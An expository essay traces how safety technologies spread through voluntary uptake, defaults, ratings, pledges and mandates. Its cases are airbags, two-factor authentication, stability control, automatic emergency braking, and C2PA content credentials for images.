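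In 2000 NHTSA lowered the speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph. It also required tests with dummies representing small women and children aged one, three and six, which carmakers phased in between the 2004 and 2007 model years. Deaths from airbags had already fallen from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002, partly because of the redesign and partly because more people were wearing belts and putting children in the back seat.

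Airbags saved fewer lives than regulators had predicted. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that an airbag alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, but in 2001 it estimated a 14% reduction for drivers. NHTSA still estimated that front airbags had saved about 14,000 lives by January 2004 and more than 50,000 by 2017. It counted just over 290 people killed by airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly nine in ten of them in vehicles built before the 1998 model year.

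## Why services made two-factor authentication compulsory

Two-factor authentication, like a seatbelt and unlike an airbag, works only if the user does something, and most people did not turn it on when it was optional. Services control their own login pages, so they could require it, and from 2021 several large ones turned it on for their users or refused entry without it. No law obliged most of these companies to act, so their decisions count as voluntary uptake, even though their users had little say.

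### What each form stops

Forms of two-factor authentication differ mainly in how well they protect against fake login pages. When a victim types a password and a code into a fake page, the criminal's program enters both on the real site within seconds, while the code still works.

| Form | What the user does | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Waits for a message and types in the code | A counterfeit page, or a thief who persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card |
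| Authenticator app | Opens an app and types in a code that changes every 30 seconds | A counterfeit page |
| Push prompt | Taps "yes" on a phone | A counterfeit page that triggers a real prompt, or repeated prompts until the user gives in |
| Security key | Plugs in or taps a small device, which costs money and is easy to lose | A weaker backup method that the service still accepts |
| Passkey | Unlocks a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face or PIN | A weaker backup method, or theft of the account that copies passkeys between devices |

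Security keys and passkeys resist fake login pages because the user never handles a code. When the user enrols, the device creates a pair of keys for that site's domain name and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random number, which the device signs with the private key. The browser gives the device the domain it is visiting, so at a lookalike address the device finds no matching key and the criminal gets nothing to pass on.

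Even the weak forms of two-factor authentication help a great deal. In research that Google published in 2019, sending a text-message code when a login looked suspicious blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on a phone did better, and security keys stopped every attack in the study. Criminals have since made tools for relaying codes cheap and easy to use, so codes probably stop a smaller share of attacks now. Relying on phones also has a drawback, since 38% of users in the same research did not have theirs at hand when Google asked for it.

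### How few people chose it

In January 2018 a Google engineer told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used two-factor authentication. According to Twitter's transparency reports, 2.3% of its active accounts used it in the second half of 2020 and 2.6% a year later. Adoption was only somewhat higher among software developers. BestHub's *Why GitHub Is Mandating Two-Factor Authentication for All Contributors by End‑2023* gives the rate as 16.5% of active accounts on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and 6.44% of accounts on npm, GitHub's library of JavaScript packages.

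The newest comparable figure is much higher. Dark Reading (2024) reported in November 2024 that 70% of Google users had a second factor enabled. Google had by then been enrolling people automatically for three years, so the figure mostly reflects that policy, and we can't tell from it how many users would have chosen the feature.

The low rate of voluntary adoption fits Herley's argument that users sensibly ignore advice when following it every day takes more effort than the small expected loss justifies. A second factor also adds a risk that a password does not, because losing a phone can lock the rightful owner out of the account.

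### Google turns it on

In 2021 Google began turning on two-factor authentication for accounts that already had the necessary details, such as a recovery phone number. For many people the second step was a prompt on a phone they already used, and they could turn it off. Fortune (2021) reported that Google aimed to enrol 150 million accounts that year and had a stricter rule for YouTube creators, who had to enrol by 1 November to access their channels.

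Google met the target. Its *Making you safer with 2SV* (two-step verification) reported that more than 150 million people had enrolled, more than 2 million creators were under the stricter rule, and compromised accounts had fallen by 50%.

Journalists read that last number in two ways. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* describes a fall in breaches among the accounts Google had enrolled. SC Media describes enrolled accounts as half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. The second comparison would overstate the feature's effect, because people who keep their recovery details up to date are probably more careful in other ways. Engadget also notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts thieves had taken over, and the announcement gave no figures for lockouts or for people who switched the feature off.

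### GitHub requires it

Attackers value developers' accounts because other people's programs automatically download the code that developers publish. In October 2021, for example, someone hijacked the npm account behind ua-parser-js, a widely used package, and published versions that stole passwords. GitHub announced in May 2022 that everyone who contributed code would need a second factor by the end of 2023.

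GitHub made two-factor authentication compulsory in stages. *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes starting with the people whose accounts could do the most damage, such as administrators, publishers of packages, and contributors to roughly the top four million code repositories. After each group, GitHub checked enrolment, lockouts and support requests. McKay (2023) reports that people had 45 days to set it up, after which GitHub required it at their next login.

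GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. Among all active contributors, including people who only comment on others' work, uptake rose by 54%. If uptake was still near 16.5% before the requirement, that increase would have brought it to only about 25%, which suggests that nearly everyone the requirement covered complied but that it did not cover many other contributors.

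GitHub's support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, even though more people were using it. GitHub credits design work it did beforehand. For example, it asked users 28 days after enrolment to check that their second factor still worked, which let 25% of users correct a mistake or replace a lost method before being locked out. GitHub also automated much of account recovery, and the number of recovery requests needing substantial staff time fell by 54%. These are the company's own figures, and they leave out anyone who gave up without asking for help.

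Requiring two-factor authentication did not settle which form people used. In September 2025 a criminal posing as npm emailed the maintainer of several very popular npm packages and asked him to update his two-factor settings. He entered his password and a current code on a fake page, and the attacker published malicious versions of his packages. Later that month GitHub said it would phase out app-generated codes on npm in favour of security keys and passkeys.

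### The cloud companies follow

Companies that rent out computing and storage to businesses moved next. Snowflake, which stores corporate data, did so after criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' databases in spring 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake introduces mandatory multifactor authentication following recent cyberattacks* (2024) reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, counted 165 targeted customers. Snowflake had offered a second factor, but each person had to enrol individually. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web* pointed out that a customer's administrators could not force their staff to enrol.

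Snowflake gave administrators that power in July 2024 and made the second factor the default for new accounts that October. It promised to block password-only logins by November 2025, then postponed the deadline to August 2026 and again to October 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the last change to customers' complaints about a complicated timetable.

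Much of the difficulty came from reporting programs and automated jobs that customers had set up to log in with a password, because a program cannot approve a login on a phone. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a tool that finds such accounts and an option to request more time. It does not give a compliance rate.

Microsoft began requiring a second factor in October 2024 on the websites that administrators use to manage its Azure cloud service, and extended the rule to command-line tools from October 2025. It allows no opt-out and makes no exception for test environments. Earlier in 2024, Microsoft had disclosed that Russian state hackers got into its corporate network through an old test account with no second factor. At the end of 2021, only 22% of its business identity customers used strong authentication. By November 2025 Microsoft described the second factor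 as mandatory for all Azure users, although customers with complicated systems could postpone the later stage until July 2026.

Google Cloud announced its own requirement in November 2024. Upadhyay (2024), a Google Cloud vice president, wrote that during 2025 it would extend to everyone who signed in with only a password. The requirement covers people who manage cloud services, but not ordinary consumer accounts or, according to Google Cloud, Google's office software and YouTube. In 2021, Google told Fortune that it expected to require a second step from all users eventually.

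Unlike GitHub, none of the three published how much support work or how many lockouts the change caused. The postponements suggest that the main burden for business customers was rewriting old software.

### Who loses when a thief gets in

A stolen password can expose people other than the account holder. In 2023 a criminal used passwords leaked from other sites to get into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Through a feature that connects relatives, those accounts exposed information about 6.9 million people. Most of the victims could not have protected themselves, because the reused passwords belonged to other people. 23andMe had offered optional two-factor authentication for years and made it compulsory a month after the breach came to light.

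Hijackings also affect a service differently from its users. Any one person is unlikely to be hijacked, but a company with a hundred million accounts deals with hijackings every day and pays staff to resolve them. It may also face refunds, lawsuits and bad publicity. The extra seconds at login do not hurt the service unless people leave. Developers cannot easily leave GitHub, and a company that runs on Azure would need months to move.

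Services that keep the second step optional mostly fit this explanation. Amazon requires it for the most powerful accounts on its cloud service but lets shoppers decide, and Google makes a similar distinction. A shopper can abandon a purchase in seconds, and a hijacked shopping account does far less damage than a hijacked cloud account. In 2023, however, Twitter withdrew text-message codes, by far the most common method among its users, from everyone who did not pay for a subscription, saying that criminals were abusing them. Sending the messages also cost the company money, while the harm from a stolen account fell mainly on its owner and followers.

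Snowflake made two-factor authentication compulsory only after the thefts, even though its customers were locked in and its reputation was at risk. 23andMe also waited until after its breach. The prospect of bearing part of a loss evidently does little to make a company act before the loss happens.

### The EU makes it law

A shop that asks for a second proof at checkout may lose the sale to a rival that does not, so individual companies were unlikely to adopt two-factor authentication for payments on their own. The EU's second Payment Services Directive removed that disadvantage by requiring banks and other payment companies to use it, under the name "strong customer authentication". For online payments, the code must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, so a thief cannot reuse it for another payment.

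The duty took effect on 14 September 2019, but the industry was not ready. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical rules, let national regulators delay enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. Some regulators then considered phasing the rule in by payment size, according to Banco de España, Spain's central bank. Britain, which kept the rules after leaving the EU, postponed full enforcement until March 2022.

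The extra time seems to have worked. EBA (2021) reported that by April 2021, 99% of EU merchants could support the check and 82% of payment customers had enrolled. No consumer service had achieved comparable adoption voluntarily.

Many payments still skip the check under legal exemptions, including those for contactless payments in shops, regular payments to the same recipient, and online payments that a bank's software rates as low-risk. A payment company that uses an exemption is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that in 2024 the check covered 64% of electronic card payments by value but only 40% by number, largely because of contactless cards.

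Within the European Economic Area, card payments made without two-factor authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. Card fraud was 17 times as common in payments to recipients outside the area, where the check was often not required, as in domestic payments. The law alone cannot explain that larger gap, since payments abroad differ in many ways and thieves with stolen cards seek out shops that don't require the check.

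Exemptions also seem to have let some fraud back in. Online card payments that banks had exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, about the same as the 0.091% for all online card payments.

Bank transfers with the two-factor check, by contrast, had more fraud than those without it. One reason is that companies exempt safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The other is that criminals now persuade customers to make the payment themselves, and the check cannot stop a customer who passes it willingly. These scams accounted for more than 70% of transfer fraud by value in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of transfer losses, compared with 38% of card losses, so their banks had less reason to intervene. In November 2025 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to make payment companies refund customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank.

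### Abandoned purchases

Retailers had predicted heavy losses. In a survey reported in InternetRetailing's *PSD2’s multi-step security likely to see half of UK online shoppers abandon*, 49% of British consumers said they were likely to give up on purchases that needed several steps. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Research note* included a forecast by the consultancy CMSPI that the rule would put €108 billion of European online sales at risk in 2021.

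In the first months of enforcement, in early 2021, about 22% of browser payments and 53% of app payments failed to complete the bank's extra check, according to card-network data cited in a submission by the Electronic Money Association, a trade body (EMA, 2022). Many of these were probably technical failures, and some shoppers must have tried again, so the share of sales lost was smaller.

Poor design seems to account for much of the trouble. Visa's *Minimising abandonment in Strong Customer Authentication* blames badly designed checks, and Forter (2026), which sells fraud-prevention products, reports that merchants who handle authentication well raised completion rates by 1% to 7%. These figures are far smaller than the forecasts, but they compare merchants who are all under the rule, not merchants with and without it.

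### American guidance and insurers' conditions

American regulators began earlier but asked for less. In 2005 the federal bank regulators told banks that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk online transactions. Many banks responded by adding security questions, which, like passwords, rely on something the customer knows. The regulators' 2021 guidance recommends multifactor authentication, or controls of similar strength, where a bank's own assessment finds a need for it, but creates no new legal duty. Federal law already makes banks cover most losses from unauthorised transfers out of consumers' accounts, and banks have tended to limit those losses by asking for a code only when a login looks suspicious.

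Since June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission has required lenders and other financial firms that are not banks to use multifactor authentication for anyone logging in to their systems. In November 2025 New York's financial regulator extended a similar requirement to nearly all the firms it supervises.

Insurers extended the requirement for two-factor authentication to businesses that no regulator covered. After ransomware claims surged around 2020, many refused to sell or renew cyber-insurance unless applicants confirmed in writing that they used a second factor for remote access and administrators' accounts. In 2022 Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company that had confirmed this and then suffered an attack. Travelers alleged that the company used the second factor only on its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. In 2025 the Canadian city of Hamilton, which had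 spent C$18.3 million recovering from a cyberattack, disclosed that its insurer had rejected its claim because it had not finished introducing multifactor authentication.

These insurance conditions are weaker in practice than in writing, because an insurer rarely inspects every server and a company can wrongly believe the answers it gave on its application form. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, began at a remote-access portal without a second factor, although its parent company's own rules required one.

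### Passkeys and the case for less friction

A passkey saves the user effort because it replaces both the password and the code. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the technology, published data from members including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Logins with a passkey took 8.5 seconds on average and succeeded 93% of the time, while other methods took 31.2 seconds and succeeded 63% of the time. The members all promote passkeys, but selective reporting is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Under the simple model of adoption, people should keep using passkeys without a law or a requirement, because logging in with one takes less effort than logging in without one.

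Users still have to set up a passkey before they can log in with one. In the same data, 36% of accounts had a passkey, and passkeys made up 26% of logins. That is well above what Twitter or Google achieved with optional codes, but the companies had promoted passkeys hard. Google began prompting users to create passkeys by default in 2023, and Microsoft made new consumer accounts passwordless by default in 2025. Passkeys therefore spread largely because of defaults, though nobody has had to threaten users with losing their accounts.

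The remaining obstacle to relying on passkeys is that people lose devices, and not every device copies its passkeys to another. GitHub therefore still recommends an authenticator app as the main second factor on its site, with a passkey as the backup. As long as services let customers who have lost everything else sign in with a password or a text message, a thief can try the same method.

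## How ratings and pledges spread stability control and automatic braking

American carmakers resisted airbags for about twenty years, but they resisted two later devices much less. Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a driver keep control of a car that starts to skid. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. Like airbags, both work without effort from the driver. Carmakers were fitting both before American law required either, which makes it easier to see what a law adds.

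### Stability control before the law

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the tail slides out on a bend, ESC brakes the outer front wheel to pull the car back into line, and it can also reduce engine power. The European Commission's *Electronic stability control* cites a 2003 Swedish study in which cars with ESC had 22% fewer crashes overall and 38% fewer in snow. *Safe passenger cars*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, draws on 15 international studies and estimates that ESC reduces the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 30% to 50% for cars and 50% to 70% for SUVs.

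These figures may be too high, because carmakers usually sold ESC first on expensive models and, as with airbags, careful drivers may have been more likely to choose it. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) questions the earlier studies.

In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write an ESC rule, and the agency issued it in April 2007. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 law review article by Mashaw and Harfst, examines how much difference the rule made. Carmakers had put ESC in 29% of their 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by the 2011 model year. The rule required ESC in 95% by then and in all light vehicles a year later. It required little change to the systems themselves, since 98% of those already on the road met the standard. The average cost was $58 a vehicle, far less than an airbag.

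NHTSA estimated that ESC in every light vehicle would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year, and it credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of these. Mashaw and Harfst object that this credit assumes adoption would have stayed at 71% without the rule. Ford had already announced that it would put ESC in all its vehicles, and a company that left out a cheap device its rivals were fitting would have risked lawsuits. Extending the trend, they estimate that the industry would have reached 100% between 2012 and 2015 without a rule. On that estimate, the rule sped up adoption by three years at most.

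The estimate also has a weakness. Carmakers gave NHTSA their plans after Congress had ordered a rule, so the 71% may itself reflect the coming rule.

Before the European Parliament voted in March 2009 to require ESC, voluntary uptake could be nearly complete where somebody organised it, but it was much slower elsewhere in Europe. In Sweden, the government, insurers and the car industry began promoting ESC together in 2003. Within four years more than 90% of new cars there had it, and by late 2008 about 98% did. Just Auto's *Germany* reports that 81% of new German cars had it in 2008, compared with 55% for Europe as a whole, which was up five points in a year. At that pace, Europe would not have reached 100% until 2017, three years after the legal deadline for all new cars.

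### How ratings make safety visible

Buyers can't learn from a test drive how a car behaves in a skid or a crash. Rating programmes test sample cars and publish a score, so a carmaker that spends money on safety can show buyers the results. NHTSA has run its five-star ratings, the New Car Assessment Program, since 1979. Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, is voluntary but has EU backing. According to SWOV, only cars with electronic stability control (ESC) could earn Euro NCAP's top score of five stars from January 2009, nearly three years before the EU required ESC on any new model.

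Insurers have a financial reason to fund tests because they pay for crashes. They fund IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which compares insurance losses by make and model. Insurers can use HLDI's data to see whether a device reduces claims and decide whether to offer a discount for it.

A rating can also change faster than a law. IIHS began testing how well cars brake for pedestrians in 2019 and later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced its original test of braking for other vehicles with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Chrome similarly strengthened its warnings about sites without HTTPS as more sites adopted it.

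But carmakers can decide that a good score is not worth the money. NHTSA added automatic braking to its ratings programme from the 2018 model year, and by 2022 about 65% of new vehicles could pass its tests. In its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA argues that ratings leave gaps and notes that only about 70% of vehicles had ESC when the programme covered it. Mashaw and Harfst's argument suggests that this share would have kept rising. The Swedish figures support their argument, although Sweden did not rely on ratings alone.

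### The pledge of 2016

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS challenged carmakers to make automatic braking standard. Six months later twenty companies, which together sold more than 99% of new American cars, promised to do so. The deadline was September 2022 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and September 2025 for heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds. A company met its promise if at least 95% of the vehicles it built in the year after the deadline had automatic braking. IIHS (2016) said the agreement would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

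The companies reported their progress each year, and IIHS published each company's results. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) found that ten of the twenty companies had already put the technology in more than 95% of their vehicles, while five were still below 50%. The rest caught up close to the deadline.

| Company | Share of light vehicles with automatic braking, a year earlier | Share when it met the pledge |
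|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | 43% (2021) | 96% (2022) |
| General Motors | 73% (2022) | 98% (2023) |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% (2022) | 99% (2023) |
| Porsche | 70% (2022) | 96% (2023) |

Demand and ratings may have been enough for the ten early companies. The late jumps are harder to explain without the deadline. NHTSA proposed a binding rule in 2023, too late to affect most of the vehicles in the table. Peer pressure, which the UK government's review expected to work in small industries, may also have helped.

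The pledge set a low performance standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A system could therefore let a car travelling at 25 mph strike the test target at 15 mph and still qualify. NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph.

The pledge also set no separate target for heavy pickups and vans, so a company could sell them without automatic braking if its lighter vehicles brought the total to 95%. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that only 6% of General Motors' heavier vehicles had automatic braking, although the company already met the combined target. All the companies have now met the pledge. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that Stellantis was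 the last to do so.

### The federal standard and the lawsuit

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking, and the agency issued the standard in spring 2024. It is much stricter than the pledge. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy, both in daylight and in the dark. The system must also brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn it off.

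NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for software, because it expected only 5% of vehicles to need an extra radar sensor.

Mashaw and Harfst's history helps explain the reaction. They argue that in its early years NHTSA tried to force carmakers to develop new devices, but met fierce resistance and lost court cases. From 2003 to 2013 it issued eight major safety rules. All of them largely required what carmakers were already doing, had promised to do or could easily do, so companies had little reason to sue. The ESC rule fits this pattern, but the braking standard goes well beyond existing practice, and carmakers sued.

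*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the dispute over the automatic braking rule. In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, and several companies asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The agency made minor changes that November, and the group's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The group challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and froze new regulations. The court has had the case on hold since February 2025.

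On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. In 2024 the agency had judged the requirements practicable, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its existing tests. It is now asking for evidence on the danger of unexpected braking.

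Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposed delay of the automatic braking rule unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to prepare. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, would fix the deadline at September 2029. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA finalizes its proposal.

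The pledge put basic automatic braking into nearly all new cars at least six years before the law will require it. A binding rule might have come sooner without the pledge, though NHTSA said in 2016 that it would keep working on regulation.

### What the date of a mandate hides

Many new cars may already have had a device by the time a law required it, so the date of the law may not show when the device spread.

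| Rule | Adopted | New vehicles that already had the device | Deadline for all new vehicles | What the rule probably added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, US | 2007 | 29% (2006 models) | 2012 models | Full coverage, up to three years sooner |
| Stability control, EU | 2009 | 55% (2008) | November 2014 | Faster uptake in the slower countries |
| Automatic braking, US | 2024 | About 90% (2022) | September 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA's proposal succeeds | Braking at higher speeds and for pedestrians in the dark |

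The safety benefits also come long after the deadline, because people keep their cars for years. Americans bought about 10 million new passenger cars a year and owned some 240 million vehicles, according to *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, a Cars.com article based on HLDI's research. Even a device that became standard overnight would therefore need at least 24 years to reach all of them. Most devices start as options on luxury models and take three decades or more to reach 95% of vehicles on the road. HLDI forecast 2029 for ESC and 2049 for forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake.

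The number of lives saved by electronic stability control (ESC) can keep rising after every new car has it, because older cars without it are still on the road. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that ESC saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, although every new light vehicle had it from the 2012 model year. In the Netherlands, an estimated 57% of cars had ESC six years after it became compulsory on new cars. Comparing road deaths just before and just after a deadline would therefore miss most of the benefit of ESC, and would attribute to the law some of the benefit from systems that carmakers had already installed.

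Antilock brakes were among the fastest devices to spread, although no U.S. law required them on cars. HLDI expected them to be in 95% of vehicles by 2015. But IIHS found no proof that they had saved many lives, so fast adoption doesn't show that a device is worth having.

### Protecting people outside the car

Pedestrian braking is the hardest case for ratings and pledges because it protects people other than the buyer. Under the simple model of adoption, it should spread slowly without pressure. NHTSA made a similar point in its 2024 rule, warning that its experience with devices that protect occupants might not apply to pedestrian braking.

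Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from 4,302 in 2010 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Lewis (2026), in *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture*, blames this partly on larger vehicles and on safety ratings that ignored pedestrians. A pickup could earn five stars for protecting its occupants, however dangerous it was to pedestrians. NHTSA proposed pedestrian ratings in 2015, suspended the plan under the first Trump administration, and decided to include them only in November 2024, after Congress had ordered it to. Euro NCAP already tested how much harm new models do to pedestrians.

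Yet pedestrian braking has spread widely in America without a law. The 2016 pledge did not cover it, but IIHS reports that today's systems can typically detect pedestrians, and partly credits its own tests. Because a car needs good pedestrian results to win an IIHS safety award, a buyer who wants an award-winning car for selfish reasons also pays for the safety of strangers, which is another case of bundling. Pedestrian braking spreads more easily because it can often use sensors the car already has for detecting other vehicles. Buyers also have some interest in not hitting anyone, and their insurers have to pay the claims when they do.

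Bundling has worked less well where protection is expensive or conflicts with what buyers want. About 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when NHTSA says current systems still perform poorly. Heavy pickups, which IIHS considers especially dangerous to other road users, were the last vehicles to get any automatic braking.

Vehicle size and shape are even harder to change. Lewis reports that SUVs, pickups and minivans rose from 47% of new car sales in 2009 to 74% in 2020, and that a person hit by a large vehicle is two to three times as likely to die. A lower bonnet would protect pedestrians without any software, but many buyers choose these vehicles because they sit high above the road, so a carmaker that lowered them could lose those buyers to a rival. The 2024 braking standard does not regulate vehicle shape.

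## Why provenance metadata reaches few viewers

Content Credentials, like pedestrian braking, mostly benefit people who did not buy the product. But a carmaker can install pedestrian braking by itself, while a credential reaches a viewer only if a camera maker or AI company, a software company and a social media platform all support it. By late 2026 many large companies had adopted some piece of the standard, but viewers still saw few credentials because the pieces often did not work together and platforms gained little by showing them.

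### From the camera to the screen

A credential starts as a set of statements about a file, which C2PA calls assertions. The standard defines 20 types, and every record must contain at least two, including one that lists what the signer did, such as "created" or "edited", and one that holds the hash tying the record to the file (C2PA, 2025). The program then bundles the assertions and signs the bundle. An AI generator can add a field that marks the picture as made by a trained model. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes further options, such as marking which part of a picture AI changed and recording the prompt.

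The program proves who signed by attaching the same type of certificate that websites use for HTTPS. Certificates expire, so the signer can add a time stamp from a trusted outside service to prove that the file and its record existed while the certificate was valid. An offline camera can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

Any edit breaks the hash, so an editing program that supports the standard checks the old record, stores it inside a new one as an "ingredient", and signs the result. A collage can have an ingredient for each source picture.

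| Step | What has to happen | What breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Capture or generation | The camera or AI tool writes and signs a record | The tool does not support the standard, or the user has left the feature off |
| Editing | The program signs a new record that contains the old one | The program drops the record, or someone takes a screenshot or copies the picture into a new file |
| Upload | The platform reads the record before compressing the file | The platform deletes the record unread |
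| Display | The platform or app turns the record into a label | The platform cannot read that version of the standard, or keeps the information to itself |
| Viewing | The viewer notices the label and opens the details | The details are behind a menu |

Uploading a picture can invalidate its provenance record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that compressing or converting a picture invalidates the hash even when the picture looks the same. A platform that compresses uploads therefore has to check the record first and then sign a new one, or rely on a hidden watermark to recover the original record.

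Some viewers also miss the metadata at the last step, because they have to look for it. Since September 2026 Google's Messages app for Android has been able to show credentials. Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the user has to press and hold the picture, tap "Info", and look for a section called "How this was made". Pictures without credentials show no such history. Google Photos names the most recent signer and adds a short summary, such as "Media captured with a camera". When another company's app has recorded an edit without specifying whether AI made it, Google shows "May have been edited by AI tools", so the viewer learns little about whether AI was used.

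Small losses at each step compound. If each of the first four steps preserved a hypothetical 80% of credentials, only 41% would appear as labels (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and some viewers would overlook those.

### Who adopted which part

Human rights groups wanted this technology before the large companies did. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS, which supports people who film abuses, began building its own tools with the Guardian Project about fifteen years earlier because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. WITNESS also approached big technology companies, including Apple around 2016, but found it was too early.

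Adobe, which makes Photoshop, started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 with the New York Times and Twitter. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA to write an open standard. Adobe could offer professional customers a way to show how they had edited a picture, and news organisations could hope to disown forgeries that carried their name.

Camera makers were slow to support provenance metadata. According to *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from the photography news site PetaPixel, Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. PetaPixel asked every manufacturer why it was so hesitant. Camera makers were waiting for news publishers to use the metadata, and publishers were waiting for more cameras to create it. This is the bootstrapping problem that Ozment and Schechter described for internet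 security. In 2025 PetaPixel spent two weeks testing a Chrome extension that displays the metadata and found it mostly useless, because almost no photographs online had any.

AI companies could add credentials more easily, since they control the tool that makes the picture. OpenAI began adding them to its images in 2024, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced them for pictures from its Nano Banana Pro model. The companies could point to these credentials when politicians asked what they were doing about deepfakes. PetaPixel objected that this reversed the project's original purpose, which was to prove that a photograph was real. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only if the owner had edited the picture with AI.

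The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches credentials to every photograph, according to Lynch and Hanna (2025), who work at Google. This spares photographers any extra effort, but Pixels are a small share of the world's phones.

Apple could have made credentials common quickly, but it built a separate system. Its Reference Image, announced in September 2026, is a camera mode in which the sensor signs the raw data before the phone processes it. If the owner later asks for a verified copy, Apple's servers check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture, and sign that picture with Apple's own key. The owner then has an ordinary photograph, which they can edit freely, and an unalterable version to compare it with. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature is optional, works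 only on the iPhone 18 Pro models, and was unavailable in China at launch. In the European Union, owners could view such images but not take them.

Social media companies joined the C2PA coalition more readily than they displayed its provenance records. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, and The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined the committee in July 2026.

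### Two tests of the platforms

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms kept their promises to label AI-generated material. Over three weeks in 2025 it put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly missed material from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read provenance credentials but sometimes used them only internally.

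In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared the results with the marks in each company's files.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which generators' files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
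| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

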